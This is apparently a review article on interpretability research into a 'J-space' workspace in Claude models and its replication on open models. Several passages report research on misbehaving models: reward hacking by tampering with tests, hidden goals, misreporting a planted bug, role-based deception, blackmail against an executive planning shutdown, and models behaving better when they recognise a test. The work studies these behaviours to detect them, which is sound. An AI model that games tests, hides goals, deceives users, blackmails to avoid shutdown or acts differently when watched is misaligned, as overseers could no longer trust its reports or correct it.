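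Another experiment tested whether the J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest. Without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each intermediate by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They then split the direction into a J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part at its original value, the success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space. This is strong causal evidence about finished models, and it fits Bernas and colleagues' finding that a small part of an activation can support most of what the model does next.

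### Tests of five workspace properties

The researchers tested the J-space for five properties that they associate with conscious access in humans:

| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | The model silently chooses an item, such as a sport, and the researchers swap it before the model names it | Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder |
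| Control on request | The model works out 3² − 2 "in its head" while copying an unrelated sentence | "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in the readout |
| Internal reasoning | "Spider" becomes "ant" | 54–70% of answers changed as predicted |
| Flexible use | The same swap, such as France for China, in questions about capital, language and continent | 76 of 192 answers changed as predicted, or 101 at double strength |
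| Selectivity | "Spanish" becomes "French" while the model works with a Spanish passage | The model named French as the language but continued the passage in Spanish |

The results for flexible use depended heavily on the subject. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 between number words did. Anthropic's announcement presents the France example without the overall success rate.

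The model was also less able to control the readout on request than the example suggests. A concept appeared there almost as often when the prompt merely mentioned it as when the prompt told the model to concentrate on it. Calling the concept irrelevant made it appear less often, but forbidding the model to think about it had little effect.

To test selectivity more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, but kept those for tokens the model was already likely to output. With the heaviest removal, accuracy fell close to zero on questions with a hidden intermediate step, but barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Accuracy on mathematics problems held up much better when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results. Anthropic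 describes this as deleting the J-space "entirely", which is an overstatement because only ten vectors were removed at each position, and only in some layers.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that still work without the J-space as automatic, but they have no way to predict which tasks will need it. They suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition.

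#### Layers, capacity and connections

The J-space behaves like a workspace only between about layers 38 and 92. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers list the next token. In between, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a position, and they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors would. The number of separate ideas is smaller, since related words tend to appear together. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the readout contained about six of them at a time, and only one or two at any single layer.

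The J-space also has unusually strong connections to the rest of the network. In the workspace layers, MLP blocks amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. When the researchers placed a concept in the J-space and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, the model named the concept in 54% of trials. Disabling the top 1% of these copying heads lowered the rate to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

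In one of the commentaries, the AI consciousness researchers Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that the method may explain part of this. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on later output, so one would expect those directions to have large effects inside the network too.

### Before and after post-training

To study the effect of training, Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained production model with its base model. In one pair of prompts, a user reports having taken Tylenol, either 1,000 mg, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". The researchers read the lens at the word "is", before the user had finished the message:

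| Model | 1,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Base | "pain", "now", "feels" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| Post-trained | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |

The post-trained model's readout contains the kind of assessment of the dose that the assistant would need for its reply, while the base model's readout follows the user's words.

In nine further prompts, the user mentioned a recent death in passing while asking for practical help, such as with preserving a late relative's letters. The researchers tracked the words "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". During the reply, these words reached the top of the readout in both the base and post-trained models, so the lens could detect them in the base model. While the models were still processing the user's message, the words ranked higher in the post-trained model. Ten prompts about unrecognised hazards gave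 a similar result, as did seven in which the model had to choose an item and keep it secret.

These suites are small, and the researchers chose the words to look for. But the results consistently point the same way, so post-training probably made the assistant's reactions appear earlier in the text. Preparing a reply while reading is less useful to the base model, because it was also trained to predict the user's next words.

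#### Signs of self-monitoring

Other tests looked for words that seem to comment on the assistant's own behaviour. When the post-trained model played a character other than Claude, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the readout at the start of its turn. Neither word ever ranked high in the base model's readout on the same transcripts. The researchers also forced the model to begin an answer with an option it had earlier rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. "BUT" then appeared much more strongly in the post-trained model's readout than in the base model's. The written answers contained no objection, and in 88% of cases the model argued for the option it had rejected.

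A further comparison used 40 concepts, 30 of them famous names and the rest common nouns. The models had to copy a sentence without thinking about the concept, and both copied it perfectly. The table gives the share of trials in which certain words reached the top five of the readout:

| Word in the readout | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Any word beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |
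| "damn" | 30% | 82% |

None of these words appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept. Anthropic writes that the words appear "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse". Gurnee and colleagues are more tentative about that reading, because they have not shown that the failure causes the words. The instruction not to think of something may be enough to produce them. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successful suppressions for comparison. The base model already showed this response, at 17% and 30%, so post-training greatly strengthened it but did not create it.

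All of these comparisons have only two points, before and after post-training, so they cannot show which stage of post-training caused a change or how quickly it happened.

### Four checkpoints of a reward-hacking model

Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave. It first learned about reward hacking from synthetic documents. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. The model then used the tricks it had learned during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and also became misaligned in broader ways that nobody had directly trained. Later safety training corrected its behaviour in chat, but only partly in coding.

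The researchers gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to three successive checkpoints of this model and to a clean baseline. Half the prompts asked for a function for the user's own system, and the other half showed a test that the code had to pass. They forced each reply to begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the top ten in the workspace layers:

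| Checkpoint | Deception-related words |
|---|---|
| Baseline, without the documents or reinforcement learning | Almost none |
| After the synthetic documents | Already common |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks | More common |
| After safety training | Less common, but still present |

One prompt asked for a program to validate credit-card numbers and included no test to cheat on. At the word "I", the baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the readouts from the other three contained words such as "fake" and "secretly".

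The order is informative because the words appeared before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. But the synthetic documents were about cheating, and a model fine-tuned on a narrow subject may represent that subject even when it is irrelevant. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote another of the commentaries, raises this concern about deliberately misaligned models in general. He also suspects that this model's kind of misalignment is easy to detect.

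According to the paper, the training concerned reward hacking, and the broader misbehaviour followed without direct training. News coverage simplified this. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* quotes the company's video as describing "a model secretly trained to sabotage code".

Nanda was more impressed by the results from a second model, which Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers and to hide this goal. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even on unrelated prompts, such as a multiplication problem, but neither appeared in the baseline.

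### Changing the J-space through training

In one experiment, the researchers used training to change what appears in the J-space. They took partial transcripts of Haiku 4.5 working on tasks, added a question about the principles involved, and trained the model only on a written reflection in reply, not on what to do in the tasks. If the model reasons with things it could say, changing what it would say on reflection should also change its behaviour when nobody asks it to reflect.

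The results supported this prediction. In the first test, the researchers placed the model in transcripts where an agent had planted a fake bug in some software, then asked it for a progress report. On a scale where 0 is full admission and 1 is presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 for the original model to 0.07 for the trained one. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in the readout. When the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25.

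A second test gave the model a role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 related vectors raised it to 0.23. Removing the same vectors from the original model also raised its score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the increase was not specific to the new training.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of base and post-trained models, because the researchers changed the training and then removed what it had added. It shows that training can put particular concepts into an existing J-space and that the model then acts on them. Nanda thinks it adds little support for the J-space itself, since other theories of how language models work could also have suggested the experiment.

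### Three meanings of "emerged on its own"

Anthropic writes in its announcement that the J-space "emerged on its own during Claude's training process". This can mean that nobody designed the structure, that it existed before post-training, or that it formed at some particular time. In the paper, Gurnee and colleagues state that they cannot say when in pretraining the J-space forms, whether it forms suddenly or gradually, or how it depends on model size. Anthropic acknowledges several other unknowns in the announcement, but not these. The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the announcement could easily conclude that somebody had watched the J-space emerge.

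#### Nobody designed it

The evidence supports this meaning well, because the transformer architecture has no component for a workspace and the researchers found the J-space only by examining trained models. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, add that training does not explicitly promote such a structure either.

Engineers designed the residual stream, which every later layer can read, and the output vocabulary that the J-lens relies on, so some of what the lens measures might exist in any transformer. The controls in the study were mostly other directions in the same trained models, such as random ones, rotated copies of the J-lens vectors and the outputs of single neurons. The study does not report the same measurements for an untrained network.

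That gap hardly affects the swap experiments, since an untrained network cannot answer the question about spiders. It matters more for the strong connections and the differences between layers. For instance, the overlap of input and output directions that Fernando and Guitchounts found in the late layers of Olmo 3 was mostly there before training.

#### It existed before post-training

The words the lens found in the base model show that at least part of the structure was already there. The researchers call the J-space "present and load-bearing" in the base model, but the comparison they describe uses only readouts, without the swaps and removals they applied to the finished models. It is therefore better evidence that the J-space is present than that it is load-bearing.

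The researchers also conclude that learning to predict the next token is enough to produce the workspace. The base model makes this plausible, but it had already encountered examples of an assistant. Its replies were much like those of the finished model, including "I'm sorry for your loss". Pretraining text can contain many such conversations, and the study does not test whether the J-space would look the same without them.

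#### It formed at a particular time

The study did not examine checkpoints from pretraining, so it has no data on when the J-space forms. It might form within a few hundred steps, like the induction heads in small models, or build up over the whole run. The results for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus also don't show how the J-space depends on model size, because these three commercial models differ in more than their number of parameters, and the swap rates for two of them were the same.

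Testing a series of checkpoints would provide the missing evidence, but a failed swap at an early checkpoint would be hard to interpret. A swap can redirect the answer to a two-step question only if the model can already answer such a question, so the failure could mean either that the workspace is absent or that the model has not yet learned how many legs a spider has. Counting only the swaps that make the new answer the model's top choice could also make a gradual strengthening look like a jump, so it would be better to measure the new answer's probability.

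Nanda suggests how the structure might form. Many circuits can share an intermediate result only if they represent it in the same direction. Each training update may reinforce a slightly different direction, but many of these directions partly align with the one that makes the model output the corresponding word. Over many updates, the shared part would add up and the rest would cancel out. This would explain why a readout based on output words can find intermediate steps of reasoning. It would also suggest that the alignment builds up gradually, which researchers could check in models with public checkpoints.

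### What the lens can miss

The lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts whose names are single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method. For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged activations from passages that stop just before that word. This worked for longer words, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes gave the answer too early.

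A readout is also only a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together without any indication of how the model relates them. The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts, and they have not measured how often this happens. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

It is also unclear whether the first third of the network contains anything the model could report, because the averaged Jacobian may be unable to read it there. An experiment that did not depend on the lens suggests that there is a real transition near layer 38. The researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the internal state varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38 onward, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other. This result does not show that the earlier layers contain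 nothing the model could report.

These limits also affect the comparisons between stages of training. If "dangerous" is missing from the base model's readout, the model may still represent the danger in a form the lens cannot detect.

Removing J-lens vectors raises a different problem, because the vectors influence output words as well as internal reasoning. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, and often wrote that the situation looked like a test. After the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail 13 times, and the share of runs in which it mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%. The researchers conclude that awareness of being tested was one cause of the good behaviour. Nanda expects a real effect, but notes that making the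 model less likely to write such words would also change its later reasoning.

### How the invited commentators judged the finding

All the commentators thought the work important, but they endorsed different parts of it. Nanda is convinced that models have what he calls a cognitive space for intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives useful though imperfect access to it. He is less sure about the more detailed claims about structure, some of which may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. His team repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results.

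Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three claims that people can confuse when they use the word "workspace". They consider the evidence strong for the weakest claim, that some internal states are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these states form one connected system, with shared rules for what enters it and how it affects the rest of the network. Butlin and his co-authors see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest claim is that the system matches the full neuroscientific theory, in which a workspace connects separate specialised modules. The paper does not show that Claude has such modules.

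Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic and call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. In their account, a conscious machine must make information available throughout the system and be able to monitor itself. They think the base model already does the first but does not seem to do the second. They also discuss important differences from the brain, mainly that brain activity loops back through the same circuits while a transformer processes each token in a single pass. Their commentary is not a fully independent check, because it supports a theory they helped create, and they discussed drafts with Anthropic's team and suggested experiments.

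Gurnee and colleagues use "conscious access" only for information that a system can report and reason with, and they take no position on whether the system also experiences anything. Anthropic writes that the experiments do not show that Claude can feel things as humans do. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flatter and more mechanical, but so did its descriptions of what other people might be feeling.

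## Outside tests of the workspace finding on open models

Anthropic released code for the J-lens, and anyone can fit the lens to a model with downloadable weights. By late November 2026, outside researchers had done so for dozens of models. Some of their studies test whether other models also reason with internal states that correspond to words. Others test what the lens reads well and what it misses, though a poor result for the lens would not show that such states are absent. A few test the interpretation that these states work like a global workspace.

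### Nanda's review and the Qwen replication

The first outside test was published alongside the paper. Anthropic had shared a draft with Neel Nanda, one of the invited commentators, early enough for Nanda's team to attempt a replication. Nanda works at Google DeepMind, a rival of Anthropic, so the review has some independence, although Anthropic chose the reviewer.

Nanda and two researchers in a mentoring programme, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 passages of 128 tokens. Anthropic had used 1,000 passages, but its comparisons suggested that ten would be almost as good. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports similar stability in Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images as well as text. In that model, even a lens fitted on a single prompt showed the difference between early and late layers.

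The team reproduced several of Anthropic's experiments, but one detail differed. In Claude's workspace layers, swapping a hidden intermediate step, such as France, worked better than swapping the final answer, such as Paris. On some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well.

This matters because the difference in Claude is evidence against a simpler explanation. A model might have a general direction for "Frenchness", which gives "Paris" when combined with "capital city" and "France" when combined with "country". Swapping France for China would then change the answer even if the model never used France as a step. If so, the two swaps should work about equally well at the same layers. Nanda thinks this unlikely because swapping the intermediate worked significantly better in Claude.

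Nanda found the arithmetic evidence among the most convincing. Intermediate values appeared in successive bands of layers, in the order the calculation used them, and directions found without the lens worked in the same bands. Nanda was less convinced that models represent ideas in English by default. English words may simply have slightly longer unembedding vectors, which would make their scores more variable and put them in a top-ten list more often.

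Nanda concludes that the lens is better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. Its directions are approximate, so it will miss some concepts and list others that are absent. These errors do more harm when researchers change a model's activations than when they only read them, because removing an approximate direction leaves part of the concept behind, and adding one also adds the error. A reader of the review tested the lens on a Qwen model that followed hints without saying so. A detector based on the lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for one based on word counts. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

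The replication also produced a new, preliminary finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the readout on ambiguous text, in one example shortly before "song" and "poem". Suppressing them made the model worse at working out the context. A model without such tokens might have the same internal state, but the lens could not show it because no single token would express it.

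### Repeating the causal tests

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated many more of Anthropic's experiments on the same Qwen model. Both work in the software industry at Fin AI Research, which is unconnected with Anthropic's study. They extended the comparison to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026).

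| Test | Claude (Anthropic) | Qwen 3.6 27B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swapped item enters the top five outputs | 59% | 85 of 124 (69%) | 242 of 399 (61%) |
| A swapped intermediate gives the predicted answer | 54–70% | 47 of 90 (52%) | 5 of 90 (6%) |
| One swap works across several kinds of question | 76 of 192 (40%) | 80 of 192 (42%) | 13 of 192 (7%) |
| The model names a concept injected into its activations | 54% | 0 of 101 | 2 of 99 (2%) |

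The swap formulas and the choice of test items differ between columns, so small differences in the results mean little. But the reasoning results for Qwen are close to those for Claude, which is good evidence that the structure is not unique to Anthropic's models.

The last row shows a clear failure to replicate. Claude named an injected concept in about half of trials and Qwen never did, although Wang and Reid counted only cases where the concept was the single most likely next word. The ability may depend on how a model was trained. In their study of looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, only the model trained to make a readable prediction after every loop could name injected concepts. The other model never did so in 97 trials, yet Wang and Reid could almost always steer it to say a different word in place of one it had worked out itself.

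Pythia's low scores are harder to interpret because it answered only 19 of the 90 two-step questions correctly before anyone edited its activations, so there was little reasoning to redirect. It still often output the swapped-in item, which shows that a direction can control a model's output without redirecting its reasoning. Wang and Reid found the same problem with a stronger form of steering, which often made models output the new concept itself. For example, if the edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question is about a first name, the answer should be "Isaac", but a model with this problem outputs "Newton".

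The structure also appeared in other architectures, though where its contents were located and how long they lasted varied. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times and rebuilt the contents in each loop, so an edit lasted only if it was repeated in every remaining loop. In Huginn, which ran a four-layer core 16 times in this test, content persisted throughout, but an edit affected only about the next two repetitions.

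Mamba models have no attention and carry information forward in a separate running state. Wang and Reid asked one which country borders the state that contains the Space Needle. They could read "Seattle" in the running state through to the end of the question, but in the residual stream it disappeared and later returned. Across four Mamba models, reading both recovered more intermediate concepts than reading the residual stream alone on at least five of six types of task. A residual-stream lens can therefore miss information that the model still has available.

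### The failed test on GPT-2

An independent tester, a self-described beginner, compared the J-lens with the older logit lens, which does not use the Jacobian, on two GPT-2 models. For 60 new prompts, they recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's final prediction for the next token. The J-lens did not do better at any of the 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. It did better at one of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the median rank was about 220 for both lenses.

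The tester tried fitting the J-lens on 150 passages instead of 30, which barely helped. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved its average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did much better. Keeping only the largest entries of the Jacobian made the J-lens appear to beat the logit lens at seven layers, but only because it predicted commas, spaces and other common tokens regardless of the prompt.

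Both lenses also share a final adjustment that favours common tokens. Without it, the J-lens put the correct token at a median rank of 40,992 in the first layer, compared with 910 for the logit lens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a random ordering would give a median near 25,000. The J-lens did worse than this, so its errors in that layer were systematic. Unusual activations at the start of each passage may have distorted the J-lens's average, which would explain why leaving out those positions helped.

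#### Whether next-token recovery is a fair test

Recovering the next token is a poor test of whether the J-lens serves its purpose. For Anthropic's question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a useful readout of a middle layer is "spider", but this test gives credit for "8". Anthropic criticised the tuned lens for skipping to the answer too early, which this test would count as a success.

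Wang and Reid found that in Qwen, a lens spanning 39 layers matched the model's final prediction only 2% of the time, but still recovered "Italy" from a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In Pythia 2.8B, the J-lens was better than both the logit lens and the tuned lens at recovering known intermediate concepts, which is the measure closest to its purpose.

The GPT-2 tester also checked predictions of the next five tokens, which is a fairer test because the J-lens averages effects on later positions. The J-lens again did worse than the logit lens. In GPT-2 small, it gave the correct tokens log probabilities that were 8 to 9 lower, and in GPT-2 medium the gap widened from 5.0 at the nearest token to 7.3 at the furthest. This result is harder to dismiss, although upcoming words are still not the same thing as the concepts in an internal state.

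#### Whether the models are too small

The two GPT-2 models have 124 million and 355 million parameters. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, give some reason to expect less orderly results at that size. They compared 23 base models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they made a table $K$ of the similarities between the J-lens vectors of 1,456 words. They then compared the tables with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which in its basic form is

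$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\lVert K_A\rVert\,\lVert K_B\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds the results. Rotating all the vectors in one model leaves its table unchanged, so CKA can compare models whose internal coordinates differ. Agreement between models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers. It rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

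The comparison makes size a plausible reason for the poor results but does not establish it, because it left out GPT-2 and measured agreement between models rather than readability within one. A better test would use larger models in which the logit lens is less effective. The tester notes that GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points to earlier work in which the logit lens failed completely on the BLOOM and OPT models. The GPT-2 results are good evidence that the J-lens is not a universal replacement for the logit lens, but they do not test the workspace structure itself.

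Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two models on one set of words, then used it to transfer the directions of other words. The transferred directions steered the second model 92% as well as those from the best unrestricted linear map. But agreement was already 0.64 when they compared only the unembedding vectors, without passing them back through any layers. Much of the shared geometry may therefore come from how models arrange their output words, with the intermediate layers contributing less.

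### What the lens selects

Two theoretical papers examine why averaging thousands of local effects produces a useful readout. Both test the tool. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate the average Jacobian to linear regression. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the present and future final states that follow from an internal state $h$. If the internal states have a Gaussian distribution, then

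$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. If $f(h) = h^3$ and $h$ is a single number with a standard Gaussian distribution, the average slope and the regression slope are both 3. If $h$ is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the straight line through the two points has a slope of 1.

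In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that errors from curved relationships and from non-Gaussian states both shrank in layers closer to the output. This could explain why the lens is unreliable in early layers. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the average and using only the strongest 10–20% of positions improved the readout.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that transformer states are far from Gaussian, since a few entries are often much larger than the rest. Anthropic's comparison with the tuned lens also suggests that the equality cannot be the whole explanation. If averaging Jacobians amounted to ordinary regression, the J-lens should share more of the tuned lens's tendency to show the answer early, although the two lenses also have different targets.

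Ostrow and colleagues start from the average itself. For an input direction $v$ of length 1, the size of the averaged response is exactly

$$\lVert Jv\rVert = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the typical size of the effect on the final states, $\rho_\tau$ is the share that survives averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c$ is the share of that which survives averaging over texts. A direction with an effect of 5 and shares of 0.3 and 0.2 ends up at 0.3, while one with an effect of 1 and shares of 0.9 and 0.8 ends up at 0.72. The lens therefore gives more weight to influences that stay similar from word to word and from text to text.

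The researchers confirmed these preferences in four open language models. They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences with several hidden variables, and changed how long each variable lasted or how fast it rotated. In nearly every case, the theory predicted the order in which the lens would find the variables.

Ostrow and colleagues' theory explains some of Anthropic's observations without needing a workspace. A direction can have a large, consistent effect while accounting for little of the variation in activations, so the J-space's small share of that variation is unsurprising. A concept the model represents while copying a sentence is similarly easy to detect because it stays constant across positions. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the selected states also form a workspace. Their theory is less relevant to the swap experiments, which test what happens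 to the answer after a direction has been selected.

Replacing the average with the exact Jacobian for each state does not necessarily help. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) suggests that context adds noise to the exact Jacobian, and reports mixed results for one variant in OLMo. Averaging discards context-specific information but also removes some of this noise.

### Whether other parts compute with the message

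Global workspace theory requires that other processes use the workspace's contents, not only that the contents be readable. He and Wu (2026) developed a test of the workspace interpretation in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* Suppose one module stores who holds a football and another stores where people are. To locate the football, the first module could send the holder's name for the second to look up, or it could work out the location itself and send that for the second to repeat. Cutting the connection would cause a failure in both cases, so the failure alone would not distinguish them.

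He and Wu separate the possibilities by transplanting a message between two stories. The original story puts Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The other story gives the football to Bill and puts Bill in the kitchen. The researchers take the first module's message from the other story and insert it into the original:

| What the receiving module does | Answer after the transplant |
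|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
| Repeats an answer contained in the message | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

They first tried this on a 6.9-million-parameter model whose modules could communicate only through a workspace. It gave the third answer in 97% of cases. They then trained two other models that differed only in their training data. Both answered nearly every question correctly but failed when the workspace was switched off. One repeated answers, while the other combined the message with its own knowledge. A third design had a workspace that its modules barely used.

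These results show that having a built-in workspace, or being damaged by its removal, doesn't establish how a model uses the information in it. Anthropic's swaps are more informative than simple removal. Exchanging France for China can change the answer to a different capital, language or continent depending on the question, which is hard to explain if the swapped state contains only one finished answer. But Anthropic did not use a design with three distinct predictions, and He and Wu have not applied their three-prediction design to the J-space. Their closest test was on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where transplanting a name that the model later looked up in a table raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

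### Looking for the structure during training

Anthropic's study did not establish when the J-space forms during training. The most direct public material on this question is *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of measurements from 24 checkpoints covering pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage. Its description also explains how one obvious way to compare checkpoints goes wrong.

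Because layers add to the residual stream without replacing it, the Jacobian from a middle layer to the end contains the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the stream's direct path, plus everything the intervening layers contribute, $D$. For a fixed direction $v$ at the output,

$$J = I + D, \qquad J^{\top}v = v + D^{\top}v$$

Two models tested with the same $v$ share the first term even if they have learned nothing in common. Suppose $v$ is $(1,0,0)$, and the layers of one model add $(0,1,0)$ while those of the other add $(0,0,1)$. The results are $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, with a cosine similarity of

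$$\frac{1\times1 + 1\times0 + 0\times1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

After subtracting $v$, the similarity between the two contributions is zero.

Olmo 3 shows a similar pattern. With the direct path subtracted, an untrained version scored 0.008 for similarity to the final model, compared with 0.509 without the subtraction. This suggests that little of the structure exists before training. Similarity then rose steadily over the checkpoints, with no reversals.

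The comparison also needs a noise floor. Two lenses fitted to the same checkpoint on different sets of 25 documents had a similarity of 0.987, so a score of 0.99 between two checkpoints is no evidence of change. It is unclear from the description whether the 0.987 was measured before or after the subtraction. This matters because, in the three-dimensional example, subtracting $v$ would lower a similarity of 0.987 to 0.974.

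Coding errors can also look like noise. The release's author made four mistakes that all gave plausible numbers. With one of them, reading the state before a layer instead of after it, the code still matched a published lens at 0.96, compared with 0.998 for the corrected code.

The release does not show when the J-space forms during training. For each checkpoint, it contains results for 32 random directions at one layer, and full Jacobians exist only for the final model. The random directions can track how much the Jacobian changes overall, but they do not provide the vectors for "spider" or "ant" at earlier checkpoints or show whether the model was using such states to reason. The Jacobian could steadily approach its final form whether the workspace forms gradually or forms suddenly while the rest of the network keeps changing. Because Olmo 3's checkpoints are public, others could fit full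 lenses to them and attempt the swaps.

*J-space, open models*, by Elie, explores several of Anthropic's open questions through six experiments, one of them on training. Elie is not a specialist, and an AI agent ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the article. The main measures are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the number of directions that the J-lens vectors occupy. These measures can track when the geometry takes shape during training, but not when a model starts to reason with it.

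Elie's persistence experiment is more informative about the workspace interpretation. The agent nudged activations at different layers and measured the effect on later tokens. The middle layers' influence seemed to level off in 128-token texts, as if they were storing information, but it kept fading in 4,096-token texts. Early layers had the longest-lasting influence, followed by middle and then late layers. The apparent plateau therefore came largely from using short texts, and lasting influence does not distinguish the workspace layers from the others.

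*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a lens fitted to the Olmo 3 base model to three post-training stages. Using the same lens throughout avoids confusing a change in the model's states with a change in the lens. But later training may also change how a state affects the output, which a lens fitted to the base model cannot capture.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looked for a different sign of a workspace during training. In the neuroscientific theory, information enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden, all-or-nothing change. Rahbar trained probes at every layer of a model and fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy, using its steepness $\beta$ as the index:

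$$\text{accuracy}(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

Here $\ell$ is depth, $\ell_0$ is the midpoint of the rise, and $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest accuracy. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, average steepness increased from 40 to 66 around step 256. If depth runs from 0 to 1, most of the rise then took about 1.6 of the model's 24 layers, down from 2.7.

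The 1.4-billion-parameter model had no such turning point. Its index peaked at 291 and then fell close to zero. Rahbar suspects the high values came from poor curve fits. Rahbar had predicted a jump when induction heads form, but the change in the smaller model came earlier. Three of the study's four advance predictions were not confirmed as stated.

The index tests the analogy with ignition and does not measure the J-space. A steep curve shows that information becomes easy to extract within a few layers, but not that it becomes available to the rest of the network or that the model can report it.

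## Other company reports that compare a model's internals across training

Several other company reports examine a model's internals at more than one stage of training. Most have a narrower aim than the workspace paper. Their researchers wanted to know what post-training had changed, often to judge how far they could trust a model's good behaviour.

### Features that grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers test a model for misconduct by inventing a situation that tempts it, such as a chance to delete incriminating files. If the model recognises the situation as a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety and capability document for a model released in 2025, describes how the company searched the model's internals for signs of this recognition.

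The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint and confirmed that it worked about as well on others. They then compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. For each feature, they averaged the activation over the tokens in a dataset and ranked the features by how much this average rose.

Several of the ten features that rose most on the tests for misconduct relate to artificial content. One fires on false statements and invented terms, and promotes words such as "fake" and "fraud". Others respond to fiction, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. Features hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents but changed a lot on everyday chat questions, where the changes were mainly in features for the format of a conversation.

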